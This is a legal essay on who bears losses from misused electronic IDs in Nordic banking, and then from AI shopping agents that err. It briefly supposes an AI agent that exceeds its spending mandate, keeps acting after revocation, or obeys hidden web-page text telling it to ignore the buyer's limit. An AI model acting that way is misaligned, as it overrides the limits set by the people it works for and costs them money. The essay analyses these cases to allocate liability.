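Suppose a small lender pays 60,000 kroner a year for BankID and loses 455,000 kroner on one loan because of a fault at Stø. The transaction limit reduces its claim to 100,000 kroner, and the yearly limit then reduces it to 60,000. If Stø made no mistake and a fraudster used somebody else's code, the lender gets nothing.

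These terms are defensible. The lender earns interest on the loan and Stø earns only a fee for the signature, so the lender is better placed to price the risk. But the terms leave Stø with little of its own money at stake when it vouches for the wrong person.

eIDAS sets a minimum that contracts cannot simply remove. A provider of trust services, such as signatures, must compensate anyone it harms by intentionally or negligently failing to meet its duties under the regulation. If the provider is "qualified", as Stø is for BankID signatures, the law presumes negligence and the provider has to disprove it. With other providers, the injured party has to prove it. A provider can protect itself by announcing limits on how people may use the service, as long as third parties can recognise those limits. Stø's exclusion of all fraud losses is a different kind of limit, because it depends on what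 caused the loss. It might not hold if Stø had carelessly issued a BankID to an impostor.

eIDAS also makes the issuer of an e-ID liable for negligently giving it to the wrong person, and the operator liable for faulty authentication, but this rule covers only logins across EU borders. Neither rule helps a lender when the issuer did its job and the holder gave her code away.

### The BankID that went to the wrong man

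When Norway still had several e-ID issuers, one bank could lose money because another had checked an identity badly. Finans Norge's *Tvistesak nr 1/2014 for Fagutvalg Kontrakt* (2014) records such a dispute, with the banks renamed Storevik and Lillevik.

In November 2013 a fraudster applied to Lillevik for a BankID in another man's name. The post office, which checked identities for Lillevik, accepted a photo bank card he had stolen from a mailbox and a copy of a passport with what looked like a police certification. The BankID rules required a passport, which the panel took to mean the original. On the first day the BankID worked, the fraudster used it to move 440,000 kroner out of the victim's accounts at Storevik. Storevik recovered 11,424 kroner.

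Lillevik accepted liability for 200,000 kroner, the limit of 100,000 for each of two transfers. Storevik also claimed the remaining 228,576, arguing that a grossly negligent issuer should lose the protection of the limit. A panel of seven bank lawyers unanimously rejected the claim. They thought the identity check came close to gross negligence and accepted that a party normally cannot exclude liability for its own gross negligence. But the limit was written into the certificate, where any service could read it, so a bank that trusted the certificate for larger sums was knowingly taking a risk.

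The panel also remarked that 100,000 kroner seemed low for the intended uses of BankID. Stø still uses that limit twelve years later, although its terms now remove it for gross negligence. The panel's reasoning suits two banks with legal departments, which can reasonably be expected to know what a certificate field contains. It would be a poor way to treat the customer whose account the fraudster emptied, and payment law treats her differently.

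### Payments: liability rises with blame

A bank must normally refund a payment that the account holder did not authorise. Under the EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, she may have to bear some of the loss, depending on her conduct. Countries may reduce her share if she was grossly negligent but did not act dishonestly or deliberately breach her obligations.

| The holder's conduct | PSD2 | Sweden | Norway since 2023 |
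|---|---|---|---|
| She failed to protect her codes, or could have discovered the misuse | Up to 50 euros | Up to 400 kronor | Up to 450 kroner |
| She was grossly negligent | The whole loss, unless the country sets a lower limit | Up to 12,000 kronor for consumers | Up to 12,000 kroner |
| Worse than that | The whole loss | The whole loss if she acted "particularly reprehensibly" | The whole loss if she broke her duties on purpose and must have understood the danger |

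According to the Supreme Court of Sweden (2022), lawmakers capped the customer's loss because the Swedish government wanted people to move from cash to cards and internet payments and did not want a mistake to ruin them. The customer's share still had to be large enough to make people careful.

The boundary between gross negligence and the worst conduct decides who bears most of the loss. The Swedish court drew it in the case of a man it calls MT. In August 2018 a caller who claimed to be from the bank SEB told him that he had ignored a letter about data protection and would lose his account unless he visited a branch by the next day. MT could not get there in time and asked for another solution. The caller had him log in with his BankID, and the screen showed the name of a different bank, Länsförsäkringar. When MT asked why, the caller answered, correctly, that Länsförsäkringar had issued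 his BankID.

That evening MT gave the caller codes from his bank security token. The fraudster used them to order a new BankID in MT's name and took 397,000 kronor from his account at Länsförsäkringar. MT admitted gross negligence, so only the remaining 385,000 kronor was in dispute.

The court held that acting particularly reprehensibly requires more than a marked departure from normal care. It includes fraud by the customer, deliberately giving codes to an unauthorised person despite having reason to suspect a serious risk of loss, and going ahead despite understanding that there is a risk of an unauthorised transaction. A court should compare the customer with a typical consumer in the same situation and consider the customer's age and experience, the pressure the customer was under and how cunning the fraud was. The bank has the burden of proof, and Länsförsäkringar could not show that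 MT had understood the risk, so it had to repay the 385,000 kronor with interest and cover his legal costs.

The Supreme Court of Norway (2022) reached a similar result the same year in the case of a woman born in 1946. On 29 May 2020, she received a call about a loan application she had never made. The caller posed as a bank employee, offered to delete the application and asked for her identity number, password and codes. She gave him codes nine times in sixteen minutes. The fraudsters changed her phone number in the internet bank, raised her transfer limit to 400,000 kroner and made four transfers. The bank, SpareBank 1 Østlandet, stopped part of the money, but 153,240 kroner was lost.

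SpareBank 1 argued that the customer had to bear the whole loss because she had given away her codes on purpose, whether or not she knew the terms forbade it. Otherwise, it said, the law would reward customers who never read their contracts. The court answered that a customer's share under the act rises with her blame, and that she bears the whole loss only for very reprehensible conduct, which requires knowing that she is breaking her obligations. On the bank's reading, an ordinary careless mistake about the terms would have made her liable for the full amount. She had believed she was talking to her bank and did not know that the ban covered that situation, so she paid 12,000 kroner and the bank paid 141,240.

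The bank had a point about incentives, because a customer who has studied the terms is easier to find liable for a deliberate breach. The Swedish test avoids most of that problem because it is based mainly on what a typical consumer would have done. Norway's newer act also reduces it, because its test is whether the customer must have understood that misuse was a real danger.

### Refund first, argue later

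The Norwegian woman waited more than two years for a final answer and risked legal costs that few people would accept to recover 141,240 kroner. The complaints board decided in September 2020 that she should pay only 12,000 kroner, but the bank refused to comply. She then lost in the district court, which ordered her to pay the bank's costs of 147,248 kroner, almost as much as the fraud had taken. She won in the appeal court, and the bank had to pay her costs there of 480,472 kroner.

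The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) changes who bears that risk. A Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She typed in her login details, and he took about 700 euros. She told her bank the next day, but it refused to refund her, saying she had been grossly negligent.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 15 October 2026 that the bank had to refund the customer first. It must do so by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them to the authorities. After refunding her, it can claim the money back if it proves that she caused the loss through intent or gross negligence. The court reasoned that the right to an immediate refund would mean little if customers had to sue to get it.

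Customers also have a duty to report misuse quickly. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025) concerned a consumer whose payment card somebody used for daily withdrawals over about two months. The court held that a customer who knows of an unauthorised transaction and delays reporting it, deliberately or through gross negligence, loses the refund, even if he reports it within the directive's outer limit of 13 months.

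Some banks already repay quickly. *Svindlet* (Jakobsen, 2026) describes a Norwegian woman who lost 600,000 kroner to fraudsters and got all of it back within a day. A researcher told the journalist that getting the money back would have been harder if the fraudsters had used the newest method.

### Customers who make the payment themselves

All these protections depend on the payment being unauthorised. In August 2022, callers posing as bank staff or police persuaded a Danish customer of Nordea to transfer 416,665 kroner in nine payments, according to B.T.'s *Storbank frifundet for kundes erstatningskrav i svindelsag* (2026). She recovered a small part of the money. Denmark's eastern high court ruled on 2 October 2026 that Nordea owed her nothing, because she had made and approved the transfers herself, even though the callers had deceived and pressured her. The court also found that Nordea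 could not have been expected to realise that a fraud was going on.

The Danish woman and the Norwegian woman believed much the same story, but one read out her codes and paid 12,000 kroner, while the other pressed the buttons herself and lost nearly 400,000. The difference doesn't matter to a fraudster, but it is strange for consumer law to leave a customer better off if she breaks the rule about secret codes than if she follows the caller's instructions herself.

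Endre and Molyneux (2023), two lawyers at a Norwegian commercial firm, defend the distinction in *Finansavtaleloven*, arguing that the bank should carry the risk of attacks on the payment system and customers the risk of their own decisions to pay. Banks must carry out payments within short deadlines and usually cannot tell whether a customer has misunderstood why she is paying. The two lawyers concede that an unusual amount, or a name that does not match the account number, might give a bank grounds for suspicion.

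Norway's complaints board took the same view in 2020 but seems to have abandoned it since. In two later decisions, the board found that fraud had made the customer's consent to a payment invalid, so the bank was liable as for any unauthorised payment. On 21 May 2026 Norway's Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on payments that a Nordea customer had authorised to fraudsters. Its *Authorised payment transaction to fraudsters* (2026) describes the issue as whether the bank breached its duty of care. This is a different basis for compensation from lack of consent, and it would let a court consider what the bank could have noticed.

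The European Commission's proposal for a new payment regulation would make the provider liable for one version of this fraud, in which fraudsters pose as the provider's own staff. Chambers' *Refund First, Argue Later* reports that Parliament and the Council have reached a provisional agreement on the regulation. The proposed rule would not cover a customer deceived by someone posing as a police officer.

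### Loans: the same mistake without a cap

Norway's caps did not originally cover loans that a fraudster took out in an e-ID holder's name, because such a loan is not a payment from the holder's account. *Ansvarsfordeling etter misbruk av BankID* (Kjørven, 2021), a law professor's lecture slides, describes the law before the new act. A false signature made the loan agreement invalid, so the holder did not owe the loan as a borrower. The lender could still claim damages if the holder had been careless with the code device or password, and ordinary law on damages has no fixed limit.

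Suppose a thief finds a holder's password on a note beside her code device, takes 150,000 kroner from her account and borrows another 150,000 in her name. If a court found that keeping the note there was grossly negligent, she would pay 12,000 kroner of the stolen money and up to 150,000 for the loan.

Kjørven reviewed 54 lower-court judgments on misused BankIDs, most of them unpublished. The courts held the victim liable in 47 cases and reduced the amount in only five of those. In 30 cases they also ordered the victim to pay legal costs. The fraudster was a spouse or partner in 22 cases and unknown in 13. Courts held victims liable for writing down a password, for using BankID on the sofa beside a partner, and for not warning the bank about loans taken by a violent husband. One victim who had written down a password was 93 and had Alzheimer's disease.

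Contested court cases are not a fair sample of all misuse, since lenders may drop weak claims and victims may pay without contesting them. Lack of a lawyer does not explain much of why victims usually lost. Of the 17 victims without a lawyer, 16 lost, but so did 31 of the 37 who had one. The likelier explanation is that courts treated almost any lapse by the holder as negligence and hardly looked at what the lender had done.

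The Supreme Court of Norway changed that in October 2020. Its *Claim for damages after misuse of BankID* (2020) describes a married couple who had misused another man's BankID to get a consumer loan of about 100,000 kroner. He had kept his code device in a bag in a cupboard drawer at work, and nobody could establish how the couple had got his password. The court found no proof that he had been careless with it.

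The court thought he could have stored the code device better, but found this lapse too minor to make him liable when compared with the lender's conduct, so he paid nothing. The lender, then called Easybank, had granted a large loan on the strength of a BankID alone, knowingly choosing a procedure with a clear risk of loss. The court added that even a liable person could have the damages substantially reduced when the other party is a financial institution that can prevent losses and spread them.

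### The man who gave his BankID to his partner

In June 2026 the same court reached the opposite result. Nilsen describes a man with mental health problems who had lost control of his finances and gave his computer, code device and password to the woman he lived with. She took out consumer loans totalling about 1.3 million kroner in his name, and a court later convicted her. One lender, Entercard, sued him over a loan of 455,000 kroner.

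The Supreme Court of Norway reasoned in *Liability for misuse of BankID* (2026) that a BankID holder must meet a strict standard of care because BankID is strictly personal. The man had knowingly handed over everything needed to use it, and for a long time he had not checked his finances, although he knew that his partner had money troubles and gambled. The court called this at least a gross breach of his duty. It found no fault with Entercard, which had followed prevailing practice in its checks.

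The court also refused to reduce the damages. Entercard had not contributed to the loss, and the man's circumstances were not special enough, even though the debt would be a heavy burden. A reduction would also have weakened deterrence and trust in e-IDs.

The two rulings can be reconciled on their facts, because the man in 2020 had given nothing away, but they are harder to reconcile on what a lender must do. Nilsen reports that the court in 2026 treated BankID as the established control routine. If every lender relies on BankID, doing so is prevailing practice, and lenders can defend themselves by pointing to a habit that the court criticised in 2020. Kjørven and 11 other experts attacked the 2026 judgment in a legal newspaper. They pointed out that courts have reduced damages for convicted criminals, including someone who set fire to a home for older people, whereas the man in the 2026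 case had only broken a contract.

### Section 3-20

The man's loans predated a new Financial Contracts Act, which took effect on 1 January 2023, so he could not use its caps. Section 3-20 of the act covers misused electronic signatures and is meant to treat a fraudulent loan like an emptied account. It works in two steps. A lender must first show that it would have a claim for damages, D, under ordinary law. The section then limits what the holder pays:

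H = min(D, c)

The cap c is 450 kroner in ordinary cases and 12,000 kroner if the loss is due to her gross negligence. There is no cap if she deliberately broke her duties and must have understood that doing so created a real danger of misuse. The first step still matters, because someone like the man in the 2020 case has D = 0 and pays nothing.

Section 3-6 of the act also requires the lender to produce evidence beyond the use of a holder's electronic signature to prove that she agreed to a contract or was grossly negligent. To prove that a consumer consented or deliberately broke her duties, the lender must meet a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

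The government had proposed removing the cap for any deliberate breach, even if the holder did not know or had misunderstood her duties. Parliament softened this proposal. The members behind the change gave the example of someone who reveals her security details to a person who helps her pay bills, and wrote that she has not necessarily acted with intent.

That example partly resembles the 2026 case. Under the new rules the man might still have lost everything, because he knew about the gambling. Someone who gave the same device to a partner with no such history would probably pay 12,000 kroner. But Jakobsen reports that Kjørven fears people who share a BankID may now have to pay when something goes wrong. It is unclear how much weight later courts will give to the new ruling's strict standard.

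### Loans in Sweden and Denmark

Sweden's caps on payments do not cover loans either, but a holder can avoid the debt under general law. *Lurad taxichaufför slipper betala för lån* (Kindbom, 2026) reports on a taxi driver whose two passengers filmed him logging in with BankID. A lender later paid out 75,000 kronor in his name. The district court and the appeal court both found that the loan did not bind him, because he had shown it was probable that the passengers had applied for it. This standard of proof is modest, but the holder has to supply the evidence, which is the opposite of the Norwegian rule.

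In Denmark, people generally do not owe loans they did not take out. Exceptions depend on how the fraudster got the login details, whether the holder knew, and whether she did what she could to prevent misuse. Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 1 vedrørende forslag til folketingsbeslutning om forbrugerbeskyttelse* (2022) gives the justice minister's account of five 2021 rulings on loans that fraudsters took out with NemID, the older Danish e-ID.

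| Court, 2021 | How the fraudster got access | Did the holder owe the loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Western high court, January | She gave her boyfriend her password, a photo of her code card and a code from a text message, and never checked what he did | Yes |
| Supreme Court, February | Her partner photographed the code card in her purse and found her password on the family tablet | No |
| Western high court, October | Unknown; he kept his code card in an unlocked room in a shared flat | No |
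| Supreme Court, November | A stranger posing as a girl pressed a man with an intellectual disability for his details | No, because he could not understand the financial consequences |
| Supreme Court, November | A caller posing as a police officer obtained the details of a woman and her boyfriend | No |

In the February case, which the Supreme Court decided against Ekspres Bank and Bank Norwegian (Højesteret, 2021), the partner had also deleted messages from her digital mailbox and briefly redirected her payments to his own account. In the police case, the court remarked more generally that handing one's private key and password to another person is hardly enough by itself to make an agreement binding.

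Danish courts therefore seem more forgiving than the Norwegian lower courts were, and they reached those results without a statutory cap. But nobody can be sure of the outcome beforehand, because a small difference in facts can decide whether the e-ID holder owes the whole loan or nothing.

Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 356 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2022) answers a question about a lender that had taken a woman to court although the fraudster had confessed. The business ministry replied that a lender breaks the rules on good practice if it keeps collecting a debt that it knows the customer neither took on nor owes. In May 2021, the government had set up a working group to recommend how to protect blameless victims of NemID misuse. A year later, the justice minister told parliament that the case law was clear.

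### Where a holder can complain

Complaints boards are meant to spare people the cost of a lawsuit, but they help more with payments than with loans. Kjørven noted in 2021 that Norway's board would not consider disputes over loans taken with a misused BankID, so those victims could only go to court. They also depended on the police for evidence. A privacy tribunal had held that a victim could not take over the investigator's role when the police stopped investigating.

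In Sweden, the banks have followed the decisions of the National Board for Consumer Disputes (ARN) under a joint recommendation from 1990. Until the MT ruling in 2022, ARN's decisions were hard on customers, so following them cost the banks little. In *Med anledning av HD mål nr T 4623-21* (2022), a letter to the consumer agency, the Swedish Bankers' Association (Bankföreningen) accepted that more customers would now get their money back. It also stressed that ARN had still found some customers fully liable, because each case depends on its facts.

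The association also objected to the agency's complaint template, which contained a ready-made statement that the customer had not realised she was being defrauded or that her money was at risk. Liability depends on what she understood, so the template supplied the decisive evidence before anyone had asked her. The objection is fair, although a customer who has just lost her savings needs help knowing which facts matter.

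### The argument over who should carry the loss

The banks' best argument is that only the holder can keep her code secret. A lender can protect itself against forged certificates, but the court accepted in 2026 that no technical measure protects it against a holder who shares her BankID willingly. If she could then escape the debt, lenders could rely less on every signature. Endre and Molyneux add that customers may become less watchful if banks pay for every fraud, and some people make false claims.

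Consumer advocates reply that banks designed the system and profit from it. Juristforbundet, a Norwegian lawyers' association that gave Kjørven its award for legal protection, credits her with exposing how financial firms took the gains from digitalisation and shifted responsibility to consumers. Norwegian lawmakers accepted much of this argument when they wrote section 3-20, reasoning that firms control the security routines, can do more to prevent misuse, and can spread the losses. A loss of 455,000 kroner that could ruin one person comes to less than five kroner each when a lender spreads it over 100,000 customers.

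Nilsen also argues that lenders can still guard against misuse when a BankID is in the wrong hands. They could telephone the customer, ask for a passport or a face check, or flag a large loan to a new customer. Entercard had no technical way to know who was typing, but a call to the man's own number or a face check might have stopped the loan.

The evidence on watchfulness slightly favours the consumer side. Sharing a BankID was common in Norway by 2021, even though lower courts had for years held victims liable for whole loans. Perhaps few people knew about this liability. In Sweden, the banks presented their joint programme of limits and delays in 2024, two years after the MT ruling made them carry more of the losses. This timing fits the theory that whoever pays will find ways to prevent fraud, but fraud had also reached record levels in 2023, which was reason enough to act.

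The case for protecting consumers is weakest when someone deliberately shares their e-ID. If sharers were never held responsible, couples would be tempted to take out loans and then blame each other. Section 3-20 handles this reasonably well by asking whether the sharer must have seen the danger, and it leaves room to excuse someone who shared because they were ill and needed help.

### When someone misuses an agent's credential

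A thief could also steal the key that Ingrid's shopping agent uses. Capping her loss makes as much sense here as it does with BankID, because she can do even less to protect a key on a company's server than a code she has memorized. The cap should apply to the whole incident. The Norwegian court held the customer liable for 12,000 kroner for four transfers together, and an agent's key could make 400 purchases in the same quarter of an hour. The cap should also cover loans from the start, so that agents' owners do not have to wait for a provision like section 3-20.

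Holders who give an agent their BankID password may have no cap on their liability. If a thief steals the password from the agent company's server and takes out a loan, the lender can argue that the holder broke her duties on purpose and must have understood the danger. She might then owe the whole loan. If the agent had its own credential, the lender couldn't make that argument, because she would have broken no rule by using the agent.

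The burden of proof should stay with the bank or lender, and the case for this is stronger with agents. A valid signature from a stolen key shows that somebody used the key, but Ingrid has few of the records that could show who did. Under section 3-6 the lender would need more than the signature. If the bank refunded her first, she also wouldn't have to sue to see a company's logs. But customers could easily make false claims that someone stole their agent's key, so the bank needs those logs quickly too. Otherwise it would either pay false claims or report honest customers as suspected fraudsters, since reporting a customer is the only way to avoid an immediate refund.

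The duty not to rely on the credential alone should carry over to agents in its 2020 form, without the defence of prevailing practice. There is little established practice for agents yet, so if that defence were allowed, the first lenders to accept agents would set the standard by which courts later judge lenders. A regulator could instead list the checks required for each kind of transaction, as the Norwegian loan norm does for BankID.

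The liability limit in the 2014 certificate is worth reviving for agents. It worked badly for Storevik because nobody at the bank was going to read a certificate field before accepting a transfer, but a program can check the limit every time and refuse any transaction above it. An issuer could state its maximum liability in each certificate and charge accordingly, so a shop accepting a 5,000-kroner grocery order would pay for less cover than a lender. The issuer would then risk some of its own money on every identity check, which it does not do when its liability is capped at a year's fees.

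## Who pays when an authorised AI agent does the wrong thing

When somebody takes out a loan with a misused BankID, the court has to decide whether the holder agreed to the loan and, if not, how careless she was. Those questions help much less with AI agents, because an agent can have its owner's valid consent and still buy the wrong thing, exceed its limit or be tricked.

Suppose Ingrid wants to take her husband and daughter to a concert in Hamburg. She signs a mandate that lets her agent buy "concert tickets, up to EUR 300", meaning EUR 300 for all three. The next morning she finds that EUR 900 has left her account. Consumers in the EU and Norway can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which will undo many mistakes made by agents. But this right doesn't cover tickets for an event on a fixed date, so somebody has to bear the loss.

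### Four explanations for the same payment

Ingrid's bank statement would look the same in all of these cases.

| Failure | What happened | Do existing rules settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | A thief copied the agent's key and bought tickets for himself | Mostly, in her favour |
| Exceeded mandate | The cheap tickets had sold out, and the agent bought dearer ones despite the limit | No |
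| Honest error | The agent read the limit as EUR 300 per ticket | Mostly, against her |
| Deceived agent | Hidden text on a web page told agents to ignore the buyer's limit | Only in part |

Payment law deals best with stolen credentials. If a thief makes a payment with Ingrid's credential, neither she nor anyone she trusted made it, so her bank normally has to refund it, apart from a small share she may have to pay.

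The bank will usually not have to refund the customer for an honest error by the agent. It would owe her nothing if she had clicked on three tickets instead of one herself, because banks carry out payments without judging whether they are sensible. She might have a claim against the company that runs the agent. The wording of her mandate was ambiguous, but if the agent drafted it for her to sign, the company is also responsible for the ambiguity.

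When an agent is deceived, who bears the loss depends largely on the amount. If the hidden text had steered the agent to worthless tickets for EUR 280, the payment would have been within the mandate, and Ingrid would be in much the same position as the Danish Nordea customer who made nine transfers for fraudsters and got nothing from the bank. At EUR 900 she has a better argument, since she never agreed to that sum.

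Liability is least settled when an agent exceeds its mandate. Ingrid gave the agent real authority, it used its own genuine key, and nobody committed a crime. A bank may also see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference.

### What US banks wrote into their terms

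In the autumn of 2026, several large US banks answered this question in their own favour through their customer contracts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a notice to customers about terms that took effect on 24 November, states that requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank may also block such tools.

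*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new section 15 of the bank's agreement, under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Wells Fargo does not check these instructions or monitor what agents do, and the customer is responsible even if the agent acted on manipulated inputs, which covers prompt injection. The agreement defines AI agents to include software that takes "non-autonomous" action, so a scheduled bookkeeping script could count. The bank may also require customers to register their agents.

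Wells Fargo's clause on revocation has drawn the most attention. Customers must revoke an agent's permission properly and in time, keep evidence that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until the bank receives their notice. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to link a customer's liability to proof of revocation.

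The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) extends to AI agents a strict rule the bank already had for human helpers. A customer can appoint a "delegate", such as a relative, and everything the delegate does counts as authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". The new section on AI agents leaves out the safeguards that made this rule bearable. A human delegate gets their own username and password, and the bank offers tools to limit what the delegate can do. The customer ends the arrangement by telling the bank, which must then act within a reasonable time. A customer who uses an AI agent has to limit it herself and prove that she ended the arrangement.

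Other banks changed their terms within weeks of each other. JPMorgan Chase's terms from 27 October bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details. A customer who gives an outside AI access anyway bears all risks and losses, even from actions nobody intended. This rule is closer to Norway's ban on sharing a BankID than to Wells Fargo's approach, which allows agents at the customer's own risk.

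Citi followed in mid-November. Its customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked, the one case that payment law otherwise decides in the customer's favour. PNC revised its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, summed up the banks' position as telling customers they are on their own.

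### The banks' reasons and the replies

A Wells Fargo spokesperson defended the revocation clause by pointing out that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see it happen. This is a good reason to require customers to notify the bank, but a weaker reason to demand evidence of their communications with an AI company, since the bank only needs to know that it should stop accepting the agent.

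In September a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes banks finding personal AI agents already at work inside customers' accounts. Many banks are badly prepared for this. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* blamed ageing systems that check identity only at login, after which an agent and its owner look much the same.

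The hardest objection to the revocation clause came from Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, who asked what happens if a customer did everything right and can prove that she told the agent to stop, but it carries on by itself. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the customer would still pay for the agent's transactions until she notified the bank. Her proof might help her against the agent's company, but it would not get her money back from the bank.

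Kacy Kim, who teaches marketing at Bryant University, said that consumers approve goals rather than every click. Treating each click as the customer's own is simple for the bank, but it is inaccurate when the customer approved only the goal.

Critics also see a commercial motive. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that the banks are locking out other companies' agents while they build their own. Citi's new terms do not apply to Citi's own agents. An agent that moves savings to whichever bank pays the highest interest would raise the cost of the banks' low-interest deposits. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, adds that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to gain access.

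A bank could have both motives, and it has little reason to carry the risks of an outside agent that earns it nothing. But a customer who uses the bank's agent and one who uses a competitor's may suffer the same mistake, and it is hard to justify covering only one of them. The Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali thought it reasonable for banks to act early, while most people don't know what agents are.

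In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies, and PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking at whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers.

### Regulation E and the person with the password

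Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase both acknowledge in their terms that contract provisions like these apply only as far as the law allows. The main limit is Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the customer normally loses at most 50 dollars if she reports the theft within two business days. The law behind the rule also prevents consumers from signing away these protections, so a bank cannot make a customer pay for an unauthorised transfer just by calling it authorised.

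This protection covers only unauthorised transfers. Under Regulation E, if a customer gives someone else the means to use her account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. The official commentary makes the customer fully liable even when a family member or co-worker exceeds what she allowed. If an American lent her brother a debit card to buy tickets for 300 dollars and he spent 900, she would have no claim against her bank.

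Neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an AI agent is such a person. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, has acknowledged that the limit on consumers' losses "may not apply when agents are involved". Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits over the question.

Banks have the simpler argument that a customer who types her password into a company's service has given a person access, since a company is a person in law. This argument is weaker if the agent runs on her own laptop, because then no outsider has the password. But calling the agent a tool does not help her much either. A transfer is unauthorised only if somebody other than the consumer started it, and if the agent is a tool, she started it herself.

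In the US, when an agent exceeds its mandate, the customer may well bear the loss instead of the bank and have to seek a remedy elsewhere, however courts classify agents. The classification matters more once she has dismissed the agent. If it counts as a person she had given access to, her notice to the bank ends her liability for later transfers. Regulation E requires only that notice, so the additional requirement in Wells Fargo's terms for evidence of revocation is hard to defend for consumer accounts. Business accounts do not have this protection.

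It also matters whether a thief was involved. If someone breaks into the AI company and uses the customer's password, her best argument is that she gave access to the company, not to the thief. Citi's clause on hacked tools could also conflict with the ban on waiving rights.

Credit cards come under another US rule and, according to the PYMNTS report from the conference, give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Use of a credit card is unauthorised if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. This gives a customer more scope to dispute a purchase that exceeded her agent's limit, but she would still have to show that the seller had no reason to believe the agent could spend that much. Wells Fargo's "Zero Liability" promise covers only unauthorised card transactions that customers report promptly, so it does not settle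 whether such a purchase is covered.

### Europe: consent in an agreed form

European law has no rule written for AI agents, although Colliander notes that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, expects that they may one day make payments on their own. Ingrid still has more grounds for a claim under the payment directive PSD2 than she would under Regulation E.

Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form that she and her bank agreed on. If the bank has agreed to accept signed mandates and hers is for EUR 300, a EUR 900 payment by her agent is unauthorised. If the agreed form is a card number and a code, and the agent had both, the bank can argue that she consented. The bank still has to prove this, and a record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough.

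The EU also requires banks to check most online payments with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and to tie the approval to the amount and the payee. If Ingrid's phone showed "EUR 900" and she approved it, she authorised the payment, even if she wasn't paying attention. If her bank let the agent pay without asking her and the payment was unauthorised, she owes nothing unless she acted fraudulently. A European bank that drops the check to make payments easier for agents takes on the risk, whereas the US terms would put it on the customer.

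She may also have a right to a refund under PSD2 that covers payments she did authorise. It applies if she approved a payment through the seller without an exact amount, as when she lets a hotel or car hire company charge her card later, and the payment came to more than she could reasonably expect. She has eight weeks to ask. A mandate for "up to EUR 300" contains no exact amount, and EUR 900 is three times its ceiling. The reasoning fits well, but a court would have to decide whether an approval given to an agent counts.

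It would not help with worthless tickets for EUR 280, because the amount was within what she expected to pay. The proposed EU rule on criminals who pose as the customer's bank would not help either.

### Actual and apparent authority

Ingrid's dispute with the ticket site depends on agency law, the rules on people who act for others. An agent has actual authority to do whatever the principal has allowed. He has apparent authority if the principal's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe he may do something, even if she has privately forbidden it. Suppose Ingrid sends her brother to a ticket office with her card and tells him to spend at most EUR 300. If he spends EUR 900, the seller can probably hold her to the purchase, and she can claim the excess from him.

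The contracts acts that Sweden, Denmark and Norway passed in the 1910s lead to much the same result. A power of attorney binds the principal to what her representative does within its scope. If he breaks her instructions, she can escape the deal only if the other party knew or should have known. Someone who acts without the necessary power has to compensate the other party himself.

It therefore matters whether the ticket site can read Ingrid's limit. If the site receives only a payment token, the EUR 300 limit is a private instruction to her agent, and the site can argue that it had no reason to doubt the order. If it receives the signed mandate with the order, it should know that EUR 900 exceeds her limit. Sending the mandate with the order gives Ingrid a defence that she would not have if the agent's company kept it on its own server.

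Software fits the rest of agency law badly. Ingrid can claim EUR 600 from her brother but not from her AI agent, because software cannot owe money. She would have to sue the company behind it, whose terms may describe it as the supplier of a tool that she operates. If a court accepted that description, the purchase would be her own act, and she would have to rely on the rules about mistakes, which usually help only if the seller should have noticed the mistake.

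A checkout program does not check for signs of confusion that a seller's employee could notice in a customer. Apparent authority depends on what a reasonable person would have believed, and when one program sells to another, nobody has formed any belief about the buyer. A court would probably have to ask what the site's owner should have programmed the checkout to verify. That question is easy to answer for a limit in a standard format but much harder for an instruction such as "nothing too expensive".

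Wells Fargo's older terms applied these concepts to human helpers, defining an authorised representative as a person with "actual or apparent" authority. Section 15 avoids the difficulty by deeming whatever the agent submits to be authorised. This makes the bank's position predictable, but it removes the protection these concepts gave a principal when the other side had reason to be suspicious.

### Ways to divide EUR 900

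The table shows how five rules would divide Ingrid's loss if the agent exceeded its mandate and whoever pays for the tickets gets them. The small share is the most a careless customer pays under PSD2. The fund's limits are invented.

| Rule | Ingrid | Her bank | Ticket site | Agent's company | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer answers for her agent | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bank refunds all but a small share | 50 | 850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
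| The seller must check the mandate | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
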